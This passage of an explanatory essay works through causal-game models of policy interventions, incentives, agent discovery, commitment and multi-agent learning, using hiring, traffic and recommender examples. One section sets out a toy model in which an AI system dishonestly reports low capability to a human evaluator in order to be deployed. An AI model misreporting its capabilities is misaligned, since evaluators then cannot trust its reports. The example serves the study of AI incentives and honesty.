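This reasoning fails when the other agents can respond. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an adversary who behaves more cautiously on learning that you have more information, and note that extra information can lower an agent's expected payoff. They raise this as a problem for the common shortcut of studying one decision while assuming that all the others follow fixed policies. They suggest using the single-decision analysis only when no other mechanism would adapt to the intervention.

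### When only some agents know

So far an intervention has been visible either to everyone or to no one. Mishra and colleagues let each agent see its own subset of the interventions. This covers leaks, private announcements, secret commitments to a policy, and deceiving an agent by hiding a change in its payoffs.

The second theorem shows that, however the interventions are distributed among the agents, the analyst can break the problem into a sequence of simpler ones. In each of these, every agent still choosing a policy sees all the interventions in force. The accompanying algorithm alternates between solving the game and fixing policies.

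To see how it works, suppose that a second firm with the same payoffs opens in the town, and each worker applies to one of the two firms at random. The council introduces the remedial scheme and tells the first firm, but not the second. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Apply the interventions that every agent sees. There are none here.
2. Solve the game. Suppose the players reach the mixed equilibrium, so both firms hire every graduate and four-fifths of everybody else.
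3. Freeze the policies of the agents who will see nothing further. Only the second firm is in this position, so it keeps the rule from step 2.
4. Apply the next interventions. The council fixes the worker's policy at "go only if lazy".
5. Solve the game again for the agents who are still choosing. Only the first firm is left, and it now rejects graduates and hires everyone else.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every policy is settled. Then apply any interventions that nobody sees, and calculate the payoffs.

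A worker who applies to the first firm gets 3/2 on average, and one who applies to the second gets 7/2, so the overall average is 5/2. The first firm earns 3/2 per applicant and the second earns 1/10.

Steps 3 and 4 both contain a hard intervention on a decision rule. The council's intervention replaces whatever the worker would have chosen, while the freezing step only records a choice that the second firm has already made for its own reasons. Without the freezing step, solving the game a second time would let the firm respond to news it never received.

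Pre-policy and post-policy interventions are special cases. If every agent sees every intervention, the analyst applies them all in step 1 and solves the game once, which is the pre-policy calculation. If no agent sees any of them, the analyst solves the original game, holds the agents' policies fixed, and then applies the interventions, which is the post-policy calculation.

The sequence is harder to arrange when each of two agents sees an intervention that the other doesn't. Suppose the worker hears about a grant for students and the firm about a subsidy for hiring. Applying both at once would reveal both to each agent. The theorem's proof avoids this by undoing interventions. For example, the analyst can apply the grant, solve the game and freeze the worker's policy. The analyst then withdraws the grant, applies the subsidy while the firm chooses, and restores the grant before calculating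 the payoffs.

As a side effect of this order, the firm responds indirectly to a grant it hasn't heard of, because it chooses a best response to the worker's frozen policy, which already reflects the grant. That may be reasonable if the firm can watch how workers behave, but less so if it has to infer their behaviour from what it knows about the game.

### Cost and multiple equilibria

Each round of the algorithm requires solving the game again. Koller and Milch's program took up to an hour and a half to find one equilibrium in their game with 34 landowners. A complete answer here requires finding every equilibrium in every round, and each one found in an early round starts a separate branch of the calculation.

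Freezing can also create outcomes that have nothing to do with the intervention. Take the original game with one firm, in the mixed equilibrium, and suppose that only the worker hears an announcement that changes nothing. The algorithm freezes the firm's rule and solves again for the worker. Hard workers still do equally well with or without a degree, so they may now go to university with any probability h. The worker's payoff stays at 4, but the firm's becomes

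3/10 + 2h/5

It was 1/2 in the original equilibrium, where h was also 1/2. It now ranges from 3/10 to 7/10 because the firm can no longer respond to a change in h. To isolate the effect of a real intervention, an analyst could assume that agents keep their old policy whenever it is still a best response, but this is an extra assumption about how they choose.

### Agents with mistaken beliefs

The algorithm also assumes that an agent who doesn't see an intervention doesn't suspect it happened, and that an agent who does see it responds correctly to the policies of those who didn't. It therefore can't represent a firm that thinks a secret decree is fairly likely, or one that believes in a decree that doesn't exist.

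Foxabbott and colleagues (2025) describe such agents with *incomplete-information influence diagrams*. The model contains the true game and a collection of other games that the agents may believe they are playing. Each game specifies what every agent believes in it, as probabilities over the whole collection. Since those games contain beliefs too, the model also covers what the firm thinks the worker thinks, and so on without limit. The agents must know their own beliefs, but those beliefs can be wrong.

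Earlier models usually follow the economist John Harsanyi in assuming a common prior, which means that agents start with the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption. In their main example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, while the system is certain that the human is testing how capable it is. The system could not be certain of this false belief under a common prior that gave the true situation any probability.

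The system has high capability with probability 1/10 and low capability otherwise. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the true capability, and gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying the system. The system wrongly believes that the human sees only its report and wants to deploy systems with low capability, so it always reports low capability. When its capability is high, the human sees that the report is false and doesn't deploy the system.

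If the system acts on these numbers, it gets 9/10 − 1/10 = 4/5 on average, but it would have got 1 by being honest. Its behaviour and the human's do not form an equilibrium of either the true game or the game the system believes it is playing.

Nash equilibria still exist in these models under standard conditions, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue that they constrain policies too little. The human assigns zero probability to the game the system imagines, so the human's best response can include any action in that game, even deploying at random. The system may then expect a human it considers rational to behave randomly, with no explanation of why.

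Their alternative is to limit how many layers of belief there are and solve from the bottom up. At the bottom, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed, which leaves an ordinary decision problem for one agent. The solution becomes a fixed policy in the layer above, and the process repeats. In the example, they suppose that the system thinks the human expects honest reports:

1. The human, as the system imagines them, takes the report at face value and deploys the system only if it reports low capability.
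2. The system responds by always reporting low capability.
3. The real human anticipates this and deploys the system only if the report is true.

A false belief that a policy has been fixed can change the outcome of a game, and we can analyse it with the same method. Suppose a rumour leads the firm in the hiring game to believe that the council has fixed the worker's policy at "go only if lazy", when in fact the worker is free to choose. The firm rejects graduates and hires everyone else, expecting to earn 3/2. A worker who knows about the rumour stays at home and gets 5, and the firm earns only 1/2 because half of the people it hires are lazy. A worker who hasn't heard the rumour and behaves as in the mixed equilibrium gets 7/2.

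The answer can depend heavily on the policy assumed at the bottom. If the AI system thought that the human expected it to report the opposite of the truth, it would expect the human to deploy it only after a report of high capability, so it would always report high capability. The real human would deploy it only in the one case in ten where that report was true, and the system's average payoff would fall from 4/5 to −4/5. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that honesty might be the default expectation in their example, but in general the modeller has to supply the bottom policy.

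## Removing an incentive by fixing a policy

People often fix a policy to stop an agent from responding to something. For instance, a regulator might feel that a firm shouldn't treat applicants differently because of what other people with the same education tend to be like. In the hiring game, this means the firm's rule shouldn't depend on the worker's rule. Fixing the firm's rule achieves that, but so do some other interventions, with quite different effects on the two players.

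### What counts as an incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of incentive for an agent with a single decision. In its models, all randomness comes from background variables, so the background and the agent's policy together determine everything else. A policy *responds* to a variable X if, for some state of the background, setting X to a different value would change the decision. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

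Suppose a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, but gender doesn't affect grades. An accurate model has to use the school, so its prediction could change if an applicant were of a different race and had attended a different school as a result. Race therefore has a response incentive, even though it isn't an input to the model. Gender has no response incentive, because an optimal model doesn't need to use it.

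The graph allows a response incentive on a variable X if a directed path from X to the decision remains after deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that can't help the agent. Withholding the high school from the model breaks the path from race. However, race then becomes useful information, so a model that received it from another source would use it. Response incentives can be desirable, since we want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button.

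An *instrumental control incentive* concerns the variables that a decision influences. Let U be the agent's utility, and let U(X_d) be the utility it would get if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and some observation o, every optimal policy gives

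E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

An agent has an incentive to control X when its decision's influence on X affects how well the agent does. A graph allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to the agent's utility.

Everitt and colleagues' example is a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the system shows ten posts to a user with moderate opinions, and that the posts are either all balanced or all polarising:

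| Posts | Chance that the user becomes extreme | Clicks if the user stays moderate | Clicks if the user becomes extreme | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 5 | – | 5 |
| Polarising | 3/5 | 4 | 8 | 32/5 |

The system gets the most clicks, 32/5, by showing polarising posts. If it showed them but the user kept the opinions that balanced posts would have produced, it would get only 4. Because these values differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. This incentive accounts for the whole choice, because balanced posts would do better without the effect on opinions.

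Mishra and colleagues use "incentive" to mean strategic dependence, which concerns how an agent chooses its policy, not how it responds to what it observes. In Hammond and colleagues' definition, a node matters to a decision rule if changing that node alone can change the *set* of best responses. This is a weaker condition than requiring every best response to change. For example, "hire everyone" is a best response both when all workers go to university and when none do, so the firm could keep the same rule. But the sets of best responses differ, because the firm's plan for applicants without a degree makes no difference in the first case and its plan for graduates makes no difference in the second.

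### Fixing the firm's rule

Mishra and colleagues set themselves the goal of removing the arrow from the worker's rule Π₁ to the firm's rule Π₂. The direct way is to intervene on Π₂. Their example is to make the firm reject everybody, but any fixed rule removes the arrow. Here are three such rules, with the worker free to respond:

| Rule imposed on the firm | Worker's best response | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
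|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | Never go to university | 0 | −1/2 |
| Hire everyone | Never go to university | 5 | 1/2 |
| Hire graduates only | Always go to university | 7/2 | 1/2 |

Under the first two rules, a degree does not change a worker's chance of a job, so nobody gets one. If the firm hires only graduates, a degree is worth 5 to both kinds of worker and costs at most 2, so everyone gets one, at an average cost of 3/2.

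The three interventions change the mechanised graph in the same way, but the worker's payoff under them ranges from 0 to 5. We can infer from the missing arrow that the firm's rule doesn't depend on the worker's, but not whether the rule is good for anyone.

A hard intervention also removes more arrows than the goal requires. It stops the firm's rule from depending on the worker's rule, but also from depending on the firm's own payoffs and on how many workers are hard-working. Mishra and colleagues' general description of this route requires only a new rationality relation that leaves out Π₁. For example, the regulator could require the firm to treat all applicants alike, but let it hire everyone or reject everyone, whichever gives it the higher expected payoff. With half the population hard-working, the firm hires everyone, and the payoffs are 5 and 1/2 as before. If the hard-working share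 fell below 1/3, this firm would switch to rejecting everyone, while a firm with a fixed rule would keep hiring.

### Fixing attendance

The other route leaves the firm's rule alone and changes the game around it. Two paths in the graph give the firm a reason to consider the worker's rule:

- Π₁ → University ← Temperament → firm's payoff. This is the path traced earlier: the worker's rule affects what a degree reveals about temperament.
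- Π₁ → University. This path represents the way the worker's rule affects how often the firm sees a degree at all.

The intervention do(University = yes) cuts both arrows into University, the one from Π₁ and the one from Temperament. The longer path loses both arrows, and the shorter path loses its only arrow. The worker's rule now has no effect on who gets a degree, so the firm has no reason to consider the rule.

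This works only if the firm knows about the decree when it chooses its rule. It then hires everyone, which gives the worker 7/2 and the firm 1/2, the same payoffs that "hire graduates only" produced in the previous table. But here the firm prefers to hire, because rejecting everyone would give it −1/2.

The worker's welfare also depends on which attendance rule the council fixes. If the council closed the university to everyone instead, the same arrow would disappear, but the worker would get 5. The firm gets at least 1/2 under any attendance rule the council imposes and announces, because it can hire everybody. But with its own rule fixed at rejecting everyone, it gets −1/2.

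### Side effects and minimum intervention sets

Mishra and colleagues call the loss of the arrow from Π₁ to Π₂ a *side effect* of the intervention on University. A side effect is a change in the strategic dependences caused by an intervention on an ordinary variable. They prove that a strategic dependence disappears if an intervention cuts at least one arrow on every path responsible for it.

Compulsory attendance removes the firm's dependence on the worker's rule. The firm's decision still depends on its own payoffs and on the distribution of Temperament, because those paths don't go through University. If fewer than a third of workers were hard-working, the firm would reject all of its applicants. The worker's rule no longer affects anything, so every rule is equally good for the worker. This removes the loop between the two rules, so we can find the firm's best rule without first knowing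 the worker's.

Side effects can also add arrows. If somebody changed the worker's payoff to include a share of the firm's profits, the worker would have a reason to care how the firm's payoff function works. An arrow would then appear from that function to the worker's rule.

To measure how hard a dependence is to break, Mishra and colleagues define a *minimum intervention set*. This is the smallest set of ordinary variables on which somebody must intervene to remove the dependence for all possible payoffs and probabilities, without touching the target's own rule. To find it, we list the variables on each path that have one of the path's arrows pointing into them, then pick the smallest set that includes at least one variable from every list:

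| Path | Variables with an incoming arrow on the path |
|---|---|
| Π₁ → University ← Temperament → firm's payoff | University, firm's payoff |
| Π₁ → University | University |

University is in both lists, so the minimum intervention set is University alone. An intervention that made the firm's payoff independent of temperament would block only the longer path. The firm would then have no reason to infer anything from a degree, but the worker's rule would still affect which of the firm's plans are ever used. Koller and Milch's test for strategic dependence ignores that effect, so by their test either intervention would be enough.

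The definition as printed counts only arrows between ordinary variables. The shorter path has no such arrow, so its list would be empty and no set could qualify, even though compulsory attendance works. To get the answer above, we also have to count the arrow from a rule to the action it governs.

But once we count those arrows, the measure loses most of its use, because the minimum is one for every strategic dependence in every game. Each added node has only one arrow out of it before we draw the strategic dependences, and it goes to the variable the node governs. Every path from the node therefore starts with that arrow, so a single intervention on that variable blocks them all. The size of the set is more informative if we can't intervene on some variables, as is usually the case in practice. Mishra and colleagues note, for example, that a government can tax workers but probably can't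 change their temperaments.

The definition also leaves out interventions that work without cutting an arrow on any of the paths. For example, hiding the degree from the firm closes the longer path at University and leaves nothing on the shorter path that the firm can see.

### Effects that outlast the incentive

Fixing a policy leaves its outgoing arrows in place, so a policy that someone chose for its effect on a variable can still have that effect after the incentive is gone.

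Suppose the company behind the recommender system fixes its policy at showing polarising posts. The system no longer chooses anything, so it has no incentive to influence its users' opinions. But three-fifths of the moderate users who see the posts still become extreme, as before. To prevent this, the company would have to fix the policy at showing balanced posts.

Fixing the policy changes how the system would behave if its users were different. Suppose people became immune to polarising posts and always stayed moderate. A system free to choose its policy would switch to balanced posts and get 5 clicks instead of 4, while the fixed system would keep showing polarising posts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of adaptation to distinguish goal-directed influence from incidental influence. On its account, a system is trying to influence a variable only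 if it would change its policy when its influence on that variable changed. Fixing the policy therefore makes the influence on users' opinions incidental, but does not remove it.

Redesigning the objective can also remove the incentive, and the effect can still remain. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. In the example, the model would predict 5 clicks for balanced posts and 4 for polarising ones, so the system would choose balanced posts. There is no longer a path from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them.

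But suppose that moderate users enjoyed polarising posts a little more and would click on 6 of them. The redesigned system would then show polarising posts only because they suit the original user, and three-fifths of users would become extreme as a by-product. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an instrumental control incentive does not cover side effects like this.

Kenton and colleagues also question whether the redesign removes the incentive. Suppose the company trains the prediction model on past clicks, as companies commonly do. Users who saw polarising posts clicked on 32/5 of them on average, because many of those users became extreme. The model learns to predict 32/5, and the system goes back to showing polarising posts. If people became immune to polarisation, a model trained on their clicks would predict 4, and the system would stop showing those posts.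 So the system adapts to how its posts change people's opinions, even though those opinions are not part of its reward.

Everitt and colleagues warned that the prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts, and suggested training the model on posts that users see one at a time. Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt and colleagues probably had this in mind, but object that the ordinary graph looks the same whether the model is trained this way or on past clicks. The mechanised graph differs, because training on past clicks adds an arrow from the node for how opinions change to the node for how the system calculates its reward. They conclude that we can trust an analysis based on the ordinary graph only if no arrows run into any of the nodes added in the mechanised graph, except the decision rules.

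Fixing the policy cuts every arrow into the decision rule, including any the analyst has overlooked, so it doesn't matter how the company trained the prediction model. The analyst still has to find out how the fixed policy affects people.

### Whether the agent has gone too

Instead of saying that fixing the firm's rule removes an incentive, one could say that it removes the agent that had the incentive. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

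Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 9/10 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

3/4 × 9/10 + 1/4 × 1/10 = 7/10

and if it goes left, with probability 3/10. Now move the cheese, so that it is on the left with probability 9/10. A mouse that knows about the change goes left and still gets the cheese 7/10 of the time. If somebody has fixed the mouse's rule at "go right", it gets the cheese only 3/10 of the time.

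Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that looks for agents in a mechanised graph whose variables carry no labels. A variable counts as a decision if the rule behind it responds to the mechanism of some other variable in a particular way. Two conditions must hold:

- The response persists when that other variable no longer affects anything else, which suggests that the system cares about it for its own sake.
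- The response stops when the decision itself no longer affects anything, which suggests that the system was responding because of what its decision would achieve.

In the original hiring game, the firm's rule responds in this way to the firm's payoff function. The payoff affects nothing else, so the first condition holds. If hiring had no consequences, the firm would have no reason to adapt its rule, so the second holds as well. The algorithm therefore identifies Job as a decision and the firm's payoff as the utility behind it. (It has to assume that agents don't switch between equally good rules for no reason.)

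Once the firm's rule is fixed, it no longer responds to anything. The algorithm would then classify Job as an ordinary chance variable, and it would not identify the firm's payoff as a utility because no decision responds to that payoff. It would find only one agent in the game, the worker, and treat the hiring system as part of the worker's environment.

Compulsory attendance leaves the firm's agency intact. Suppose the firm's loss from hiring a lazy worker rises from 2 to 5. With everybody at university, hiring everyone now gives the firm −1 and rejecting everyone gives it −1/2, so a firm that is free to choose starts rejecting people. A firm whose rule is fixed at "hire everyone" keeps hiring and gets −1. Both interventions remove the firm's incentive, but by the adaptation test only fixing the firm's rule also removes its agency. Fixing attendance removes the worker's agency over that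 decision instead, because the worker can no longer adapt it.

The answer also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat AI systems that learn by trial and error in much the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy is generally not an agent after training stops.

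The origin of a fixed policy therefore matters. Suppose the company trains the recommender to get clicks and then freezes it. The frozen policy no longer adapts, but training selected it partly for its effect on opinions, so the larger system did aim at changing them. If a regulator had picked the same policy by tossing a coin, that effect would have played no part in the choice. Users would see the same posts in both cases, but the trained policy is more worrying if the company plans to retrain it, since the next version will adapt to whatever influences people then.

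A modeller can also wrongly treat something as fixed. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which a "critic" estimates the reward from each action and an "actor" chooses actions based on those estimates. If we draw the actor as fixed machinery, the critic appears to be the only agent, and its only aim is to make accurate estimates. We would then wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, because the graph omits how the actor adapts its choices to the critic's estimates. Writing do(Π = π) in a model is justified only if something in the world stops the policy from adapting.

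### The reply that the intervention is local

Someone who favours fixing the firm's rule could object that the firm is still in the model. The intervention replaces one rationality relation and leaves everything else unchanged, including the firm's payoff function. We relied on this when we said that "reject everyone" gives the firm −1/2 and "hire everyone" gives it 1/2. If fixing the rule had removed the firm's preferences, we couldn't say that it was worse off under one rule than under the other.

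Mishra and colleagues' inverse operation supports this reply, since it lets the firm choose its rule again without restoring any preferences. The firm's next choice depends on the rule it had. If it had been rejecting everyone, it would gain 1 by hiring the workers who have stayed away from university. If it had either of the other two rules, it is already playing a best response to the worker, so it may not change anything. But in all three cases the firm's choice again depends on the worker's policy, and the firm would reconsider if different people started getting degrees.

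In a causal game, we can also still call Job the firm's decision even when its policy is fixed. In Hammond and colleagues' framework, a rationality relation can describe any way of choosing, even acting at random at every decision, so a constant relation is an extreme case. The modeller also stipulates who the agents are. Kenton and colleagues instead want to discover the agents from how a system behaves, so they would find no agent at that decision if the firm never adapted its hiring.

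The reply is right that the firm still has its preferences, but this makes it harder to claim that the intervention has removed the firm's incentive. The firm would still like to take the worker's policy into account but can't do so when hiring. Under compulsory attendance, by contrast, it is free to do so but has no reason to. The difference may not matter if the aim is only to make hiring predictable.

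A regulator might fix a firm's hiring rule at "hire everyone" but leave the firm free to set wages. The firm's hiring then no longer depends on who goes to university, but its wages still can. If few of the applicants without degrees are hard-working, the firm can offer them a wage so low that hardly any accept.

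## Fixing one player's policy to change what the others do

A firm with a fixed hiring rule no longer responds to workers, but workers still take the rule into account when they decide whether to go to university. An outsider, or sometimes the player itself, can therefore fix one player's policy purely for its effect on the others.

### Commitment

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player (the leader) commits to a policy, and another (the follower) learns of it and plays a best response. Mishra and colleagues take an example from the computer scientists Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer. The leader chooses T or B, and the follower chooses L or R without seeing the leader's action. The leader's payoff comes first:

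| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets 1 more from T than from B, whatever the follower does. The follower prefers L against T and R against B. If both are free to choose, the only equilibrium is for the leader to play T and the follower to play L, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1.

Now suppose the leader commits to B and the follower knows it. The follower plays R, so the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 2. To see where the leader's gain comes from, let p be the probability that the leader plays T and q the probability that the follower plays L. The leader's expected payoff is

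3 + p − 2q

Committing to B lowers p from 1 to 0, which reduces the leader's payoff by 1. But it also lowers q from 1 to 0, which increases the leader's payoff by 2.

A promise to play B would not be enough, because once the follower had settled on R, the leader could get 4 instead of 3 by switching to T. A follower who foresaw this would play L, so something has to hold the leader to B. The calculation is the same if an outsider imposes B, although the leader's consent may matter morally.

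The leader can do even better by committing to a random policy. L gives the follower 1 if the leader plays T, for an expected payoff of p. R gives the follower 2 if the leader plays B, for an expected payoff of 2(1 − p). The follower therefore prefers R if

2(1 − p) > p, which means p < 2/3

Below this threshold, the follower plays R and the leader gets 3 + p. Above it, the follower plays L and the leader gets 1 + p, which is never more than 2. So the leader wants p to be as high as possible without making the follower switch to L:

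| Leader's commitment | Follower's response | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the equilibrium) | L | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | R | 3 | 2 |
| T with probability 1/2 | R | 7/2 | 1 |
| T with probability 2/3 | R, if it breaks ties in the leader's favour | 11/3 | 2/3 |

When p is 2/3, L and R are equally good for the follower. Mishra and colleagues assume the follower then plays R, so they give 11/3 as the leader's maximum payoff. If we instead allow every best response, as Hammond and colleagues do, the leader's payoff at p = 2/3 can be anything from 5/3 to 11/3. A cautious leader could play T with probability 0.66 and expect 3.66, because the follower then strictly prefers R.

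Mishra and colleagues point out that committing to B makes both players better off than in the equilibrium. But a leader who cares only about its own payoff would choose a probability close to 2/3, and the follower would then get about 2/3 instead of its equilibrium payoff of 1.

A random commitment works only if the follower knows the policy but not the action. Suppose the leader tosses a coin in public and plays T on heads and B on tails. The follower plays L after heads and R after tails, so the leader gets 2 after heads and 3 after tails, an average of 5/2 instead of 7/2. If the follower always saw the action first, the leader's best commitment would be to play B every time.

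Like any fixed policy, the commitment breaks the loop between the two players' decision rules, so the follower faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem. Mishra and colleagues note that the follower then has no reason to randomise.

### A commitment nobody hears about

If the leader commits to B without the follower knowing, the follower still expects T and plays L. The leader then gets 1, less than the 2 it would have got without committing.

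Mishra and colleagues print 2 as the leader's payoff in this case, but that contradicts their own payoff table. They correctly have the follower playing L, and the table gives the leader 1 for B against L. The leader gets 2 only by playing T, which the commitment rules out. (There is another slip in their version with an informed follower, where the formula fixes the leader's action at T but the text says B. The payoff they report there, 3, is correct for B.)

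A secret commitment to B can only hurt the leader, because B gives the leader a payoff 1 lower than T does, whichever response the follower chooses. Committing helps the leader only through the follower's reaction.

### Commitment in the hiring game

The firm in the hiring game can also gain by committing to a policy. We saw that no equilibrium has exactly the hard workers going to university. But suppose the firm commits publicly to hiring every graduate, and to hiring everyone else with probability slightly above 3/5. A degree then raises a worker's chance of a job by slightly less than 2/5, so hard workers, who need an increase of 1/5, go to university, while lazy workers, who need 2/5, do not.

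As the probability of hiring an applicant without a degree approaches 3/5, the firm's expected payoff approaches

1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 3/5 × 2 = 9/10

The firm gets only 1/2 in every equilibrium of the original game. The commitment requires it to keep hiring people it knows are lazy, losing 2 on each. A firm free to reconsider would reject them all, so no equilibrium sorts workers this way.

Some of this gain comes out of the workers' payoffs. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 and a lazy worker gets about 3/5 × 5 = 3, so the average is about 7/2. This is the same as in the all-university equilibria and less than in the others.

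If the worker commits instead, the best policy is never to go to university. The firm then hires everyone it sees, and the worker gets 5. This outcome is already one of the equilibria, so the commitment only determines which equilibrium the players reach. Unlike the firm's commitment, it lasts without enforcement, because the worker would gain nothing from a degree.

### Assigning routes to some drivers

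A traffic authority may be able to fix the routes of some drivers but not others. Suppose two roads connect a suburb to a city. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours if a share x of all drivers use it, so it takes an hour only when everybody does. If all the drivers choose for themselves, they all take the short road, and everyone spends an hour travelling.

Now suppose the authority assigns a share α of the drivers to the long road, where α is at most 1/2. Everyone else still takes the short road, which now takes 1 − α hours. The average travel time is

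α × 1 + (1 − α) × (1 − α) = α + (1 − α)²

The average travel time is 1 hour when α is 0, 0.8125 hours when α is 1/4, and 0.75 hours when α is 1/2. No split of the drivers gives a lower average than 0.75 hours, so an authority that controlled more than half of the drivers should still send only half of all drivers along the long road.

The assigned drivers take longer than the free ones, an hour compared with 45 minutes when α is 1/4. The assigned drivers are no worse off than when everyone chose freely, but any one of them could save 15 minutes by switching to the short road, so the authority has to keep enforcing the assignment. It could spread the longer trips across drivers by assigning different ones each day.

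In this example, the free drivers take the same road as before. In others, they change their route and undo some of what the authority has done. Suppose the short road is narrower, and takes 4x/3 hours. If everyone is free to choose, three-quarters of the drivers take it, at which point it takes an hour, and the rest take the long road. If the authority then assigns a quarter of all drivers to the long road, the free drivers who were using that road move to the short one until it takes an hour again. The average doesn't change until the authority controls more than a quarter of the traffic:

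| Share of drivers the authority controls | Average hours if the short road takes x | Average hours if the short road takes 4x/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.8125 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| 5/8 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |

The last row gives the lowest possible average for each pair of roads.

*Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (Anil Kumar and Marathe, 2001) describes the general problem. There are any number of parallel roads, and delay depends on traffic differently on each. A leader controls some share of the traffic and wants to minimize the total delay after the selfish users have reacted. The paper continues work by Tim Roughgarden, who proved that if the leader controls a share α and chooses well, the total delay is at most 1/α times the optimum, provided that more traffic never makes a road faster. If the delay on each road rises in a straight line with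 its traffic, he proved a limit of 4/(3 + α). The narrow road reaches this second limit when α is 1/4, since 1 ÷ 0.8125 = 16/13 = 4/(3 + 1/4).

The leader can guarantee these limits by working out the best way to route all the traffic, then filling the roads that would be slowest under that plan first. The intuition is that selfish drivers will avoid those roads, so the leader should use its own drivers there. For two roads, the argument for the limit of 1/α is short. Suppose that in the best plan, the slower road carries a share s of the drivers and takes d hours. These drivers alone contribute s × d to the average, so the best possible average is at least that much. There are two cases:

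- If α is at least s, the leader fills the slower road to its planned level and sends any other drivers it controls along the faster one. The free drivers choose the faster road too, so the result is the best plan.
- If α is less than s, the leader sends all its drivers along the slower road. Whatever the free drivers do, at least one of the roads carries no more traffic than planned, so it takes at most d hours. Free drivers would move to that road if the other one took longer than d. If it is the faster road that is below its planned level, there must be free drivers on the slower one who can move. So nobody travels for more than d hours, and the average is at most d. This is at most 1/s times the optimum, which is less than 1/α.

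The limit of 1/α can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the short road takes an hour when three-quarters of the drivers use it, but almost no time when slightly fewer do. An authority that controls a quarter of the drivers can't bring the average below an hour, because the free drivers fill the short road until three-quarters of all drivers are on it. If the authority controlled slightly more drivers, it could bring the average down to about 15 minutes.

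### Guiding one agent in a team of learners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn by trial and error to earn rewards, which they often share as a team. There may be many equilibria, and the agents may settle on a poor one. Guiding every agent can be difficult or require a lot of resources. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes guiding a single agent and relying on the others to adapt.

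They illustrate the idea with two logistics companies that share a warehouse. Each can organise its robots to save space or to move items quickly. Company A's payoff comes first:

| | B saves space | B prioritises speed |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A prioritises speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both companies saving space is an equilibrium, and so is both prioritising speed. If somebody fixes A's policy at saving space, B gets 9 by saving space and 6 by prioritising speed, so B saves space too and they reach the better equilibrium. A then has no reason to change its policy, even if it is later free to.

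Liu and colleagues don't fix A's policy, but make saving space more attractive to A. To see the difference, suppose A gets a bonus b for saving space, and expects B to save space with probability r. A then prefers to save space if

9r + 3(1 − r) + b > 6r + 5(1 − r), which means r > (2 − b)/5

Without a bonus, A saves space only if it thinks B will do so with probability above 2/5. A bonus of 1 lowers this threshold to 1/5, but both companies prioritising speed is still an equilibrium. The bonus must be greater than 2 for A to save space whatever it expects B to do, and the result is then the same as fixing A's policy.

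In the experiments, the intervention gives the targeted agent an extra reward for pursuing an additional goal, on top of the team's reward for the task, and a small neural network called a *pre-policy module*. The module turns the agent's observations and the extra reward from the previous step into a list of numbers, which become an additional input to the part of the agent that estimates how good its options are. The agent and the module learn together, while the agent's teammates learn only from the task reward.

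Liu and colleagues tested this on two tasks:

- In a navigation task, three agents have to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. The targeted agent's extra reward is higher the closer it is to a particular landmark. In one version this is a landmark chosen in advance, and in another it is whichever landmark is farthest from its teammates.
- In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and have to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. They can give only a limited number of hints. The extra reward encourages the targeted agent to follow a convention used by human players. One such convention is to warn a teammate who holds a 5, because there is only one 5 of each colour and the teammate might discard it by mistake.

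They compared their method with several alternatives, training each one five times and reporting the scores as graphs with 95% confidence intervals. In words, their main findings were as follows:

| Alternative | How the targeted method compared on the task | How it compared on the additional goal |
|---|---|---|
| The same learning algorithms with no guidance | Generally better | Generally better |
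| The extra reward without the module | Better | About the same |
| The module on every agent | About the same in the main comparison, better in four-player Hanabi | Better |
| Two methods that give every agent a different kind of extra reward | Better | Not applicable |

The comparison with guiding every agent is the most relevant to whether one agent can change what the others do. Both methods use the same additional goal, and guiding one agent was at least as good for the team. The unguided agents and the two methods in the last row had no information about the human conventions, so it is less surprising that they did worse. The benefit over unguided agents also depends on how those agents learn. When they all shared the same network parameters, they often did about as well as the team with one guided agent.

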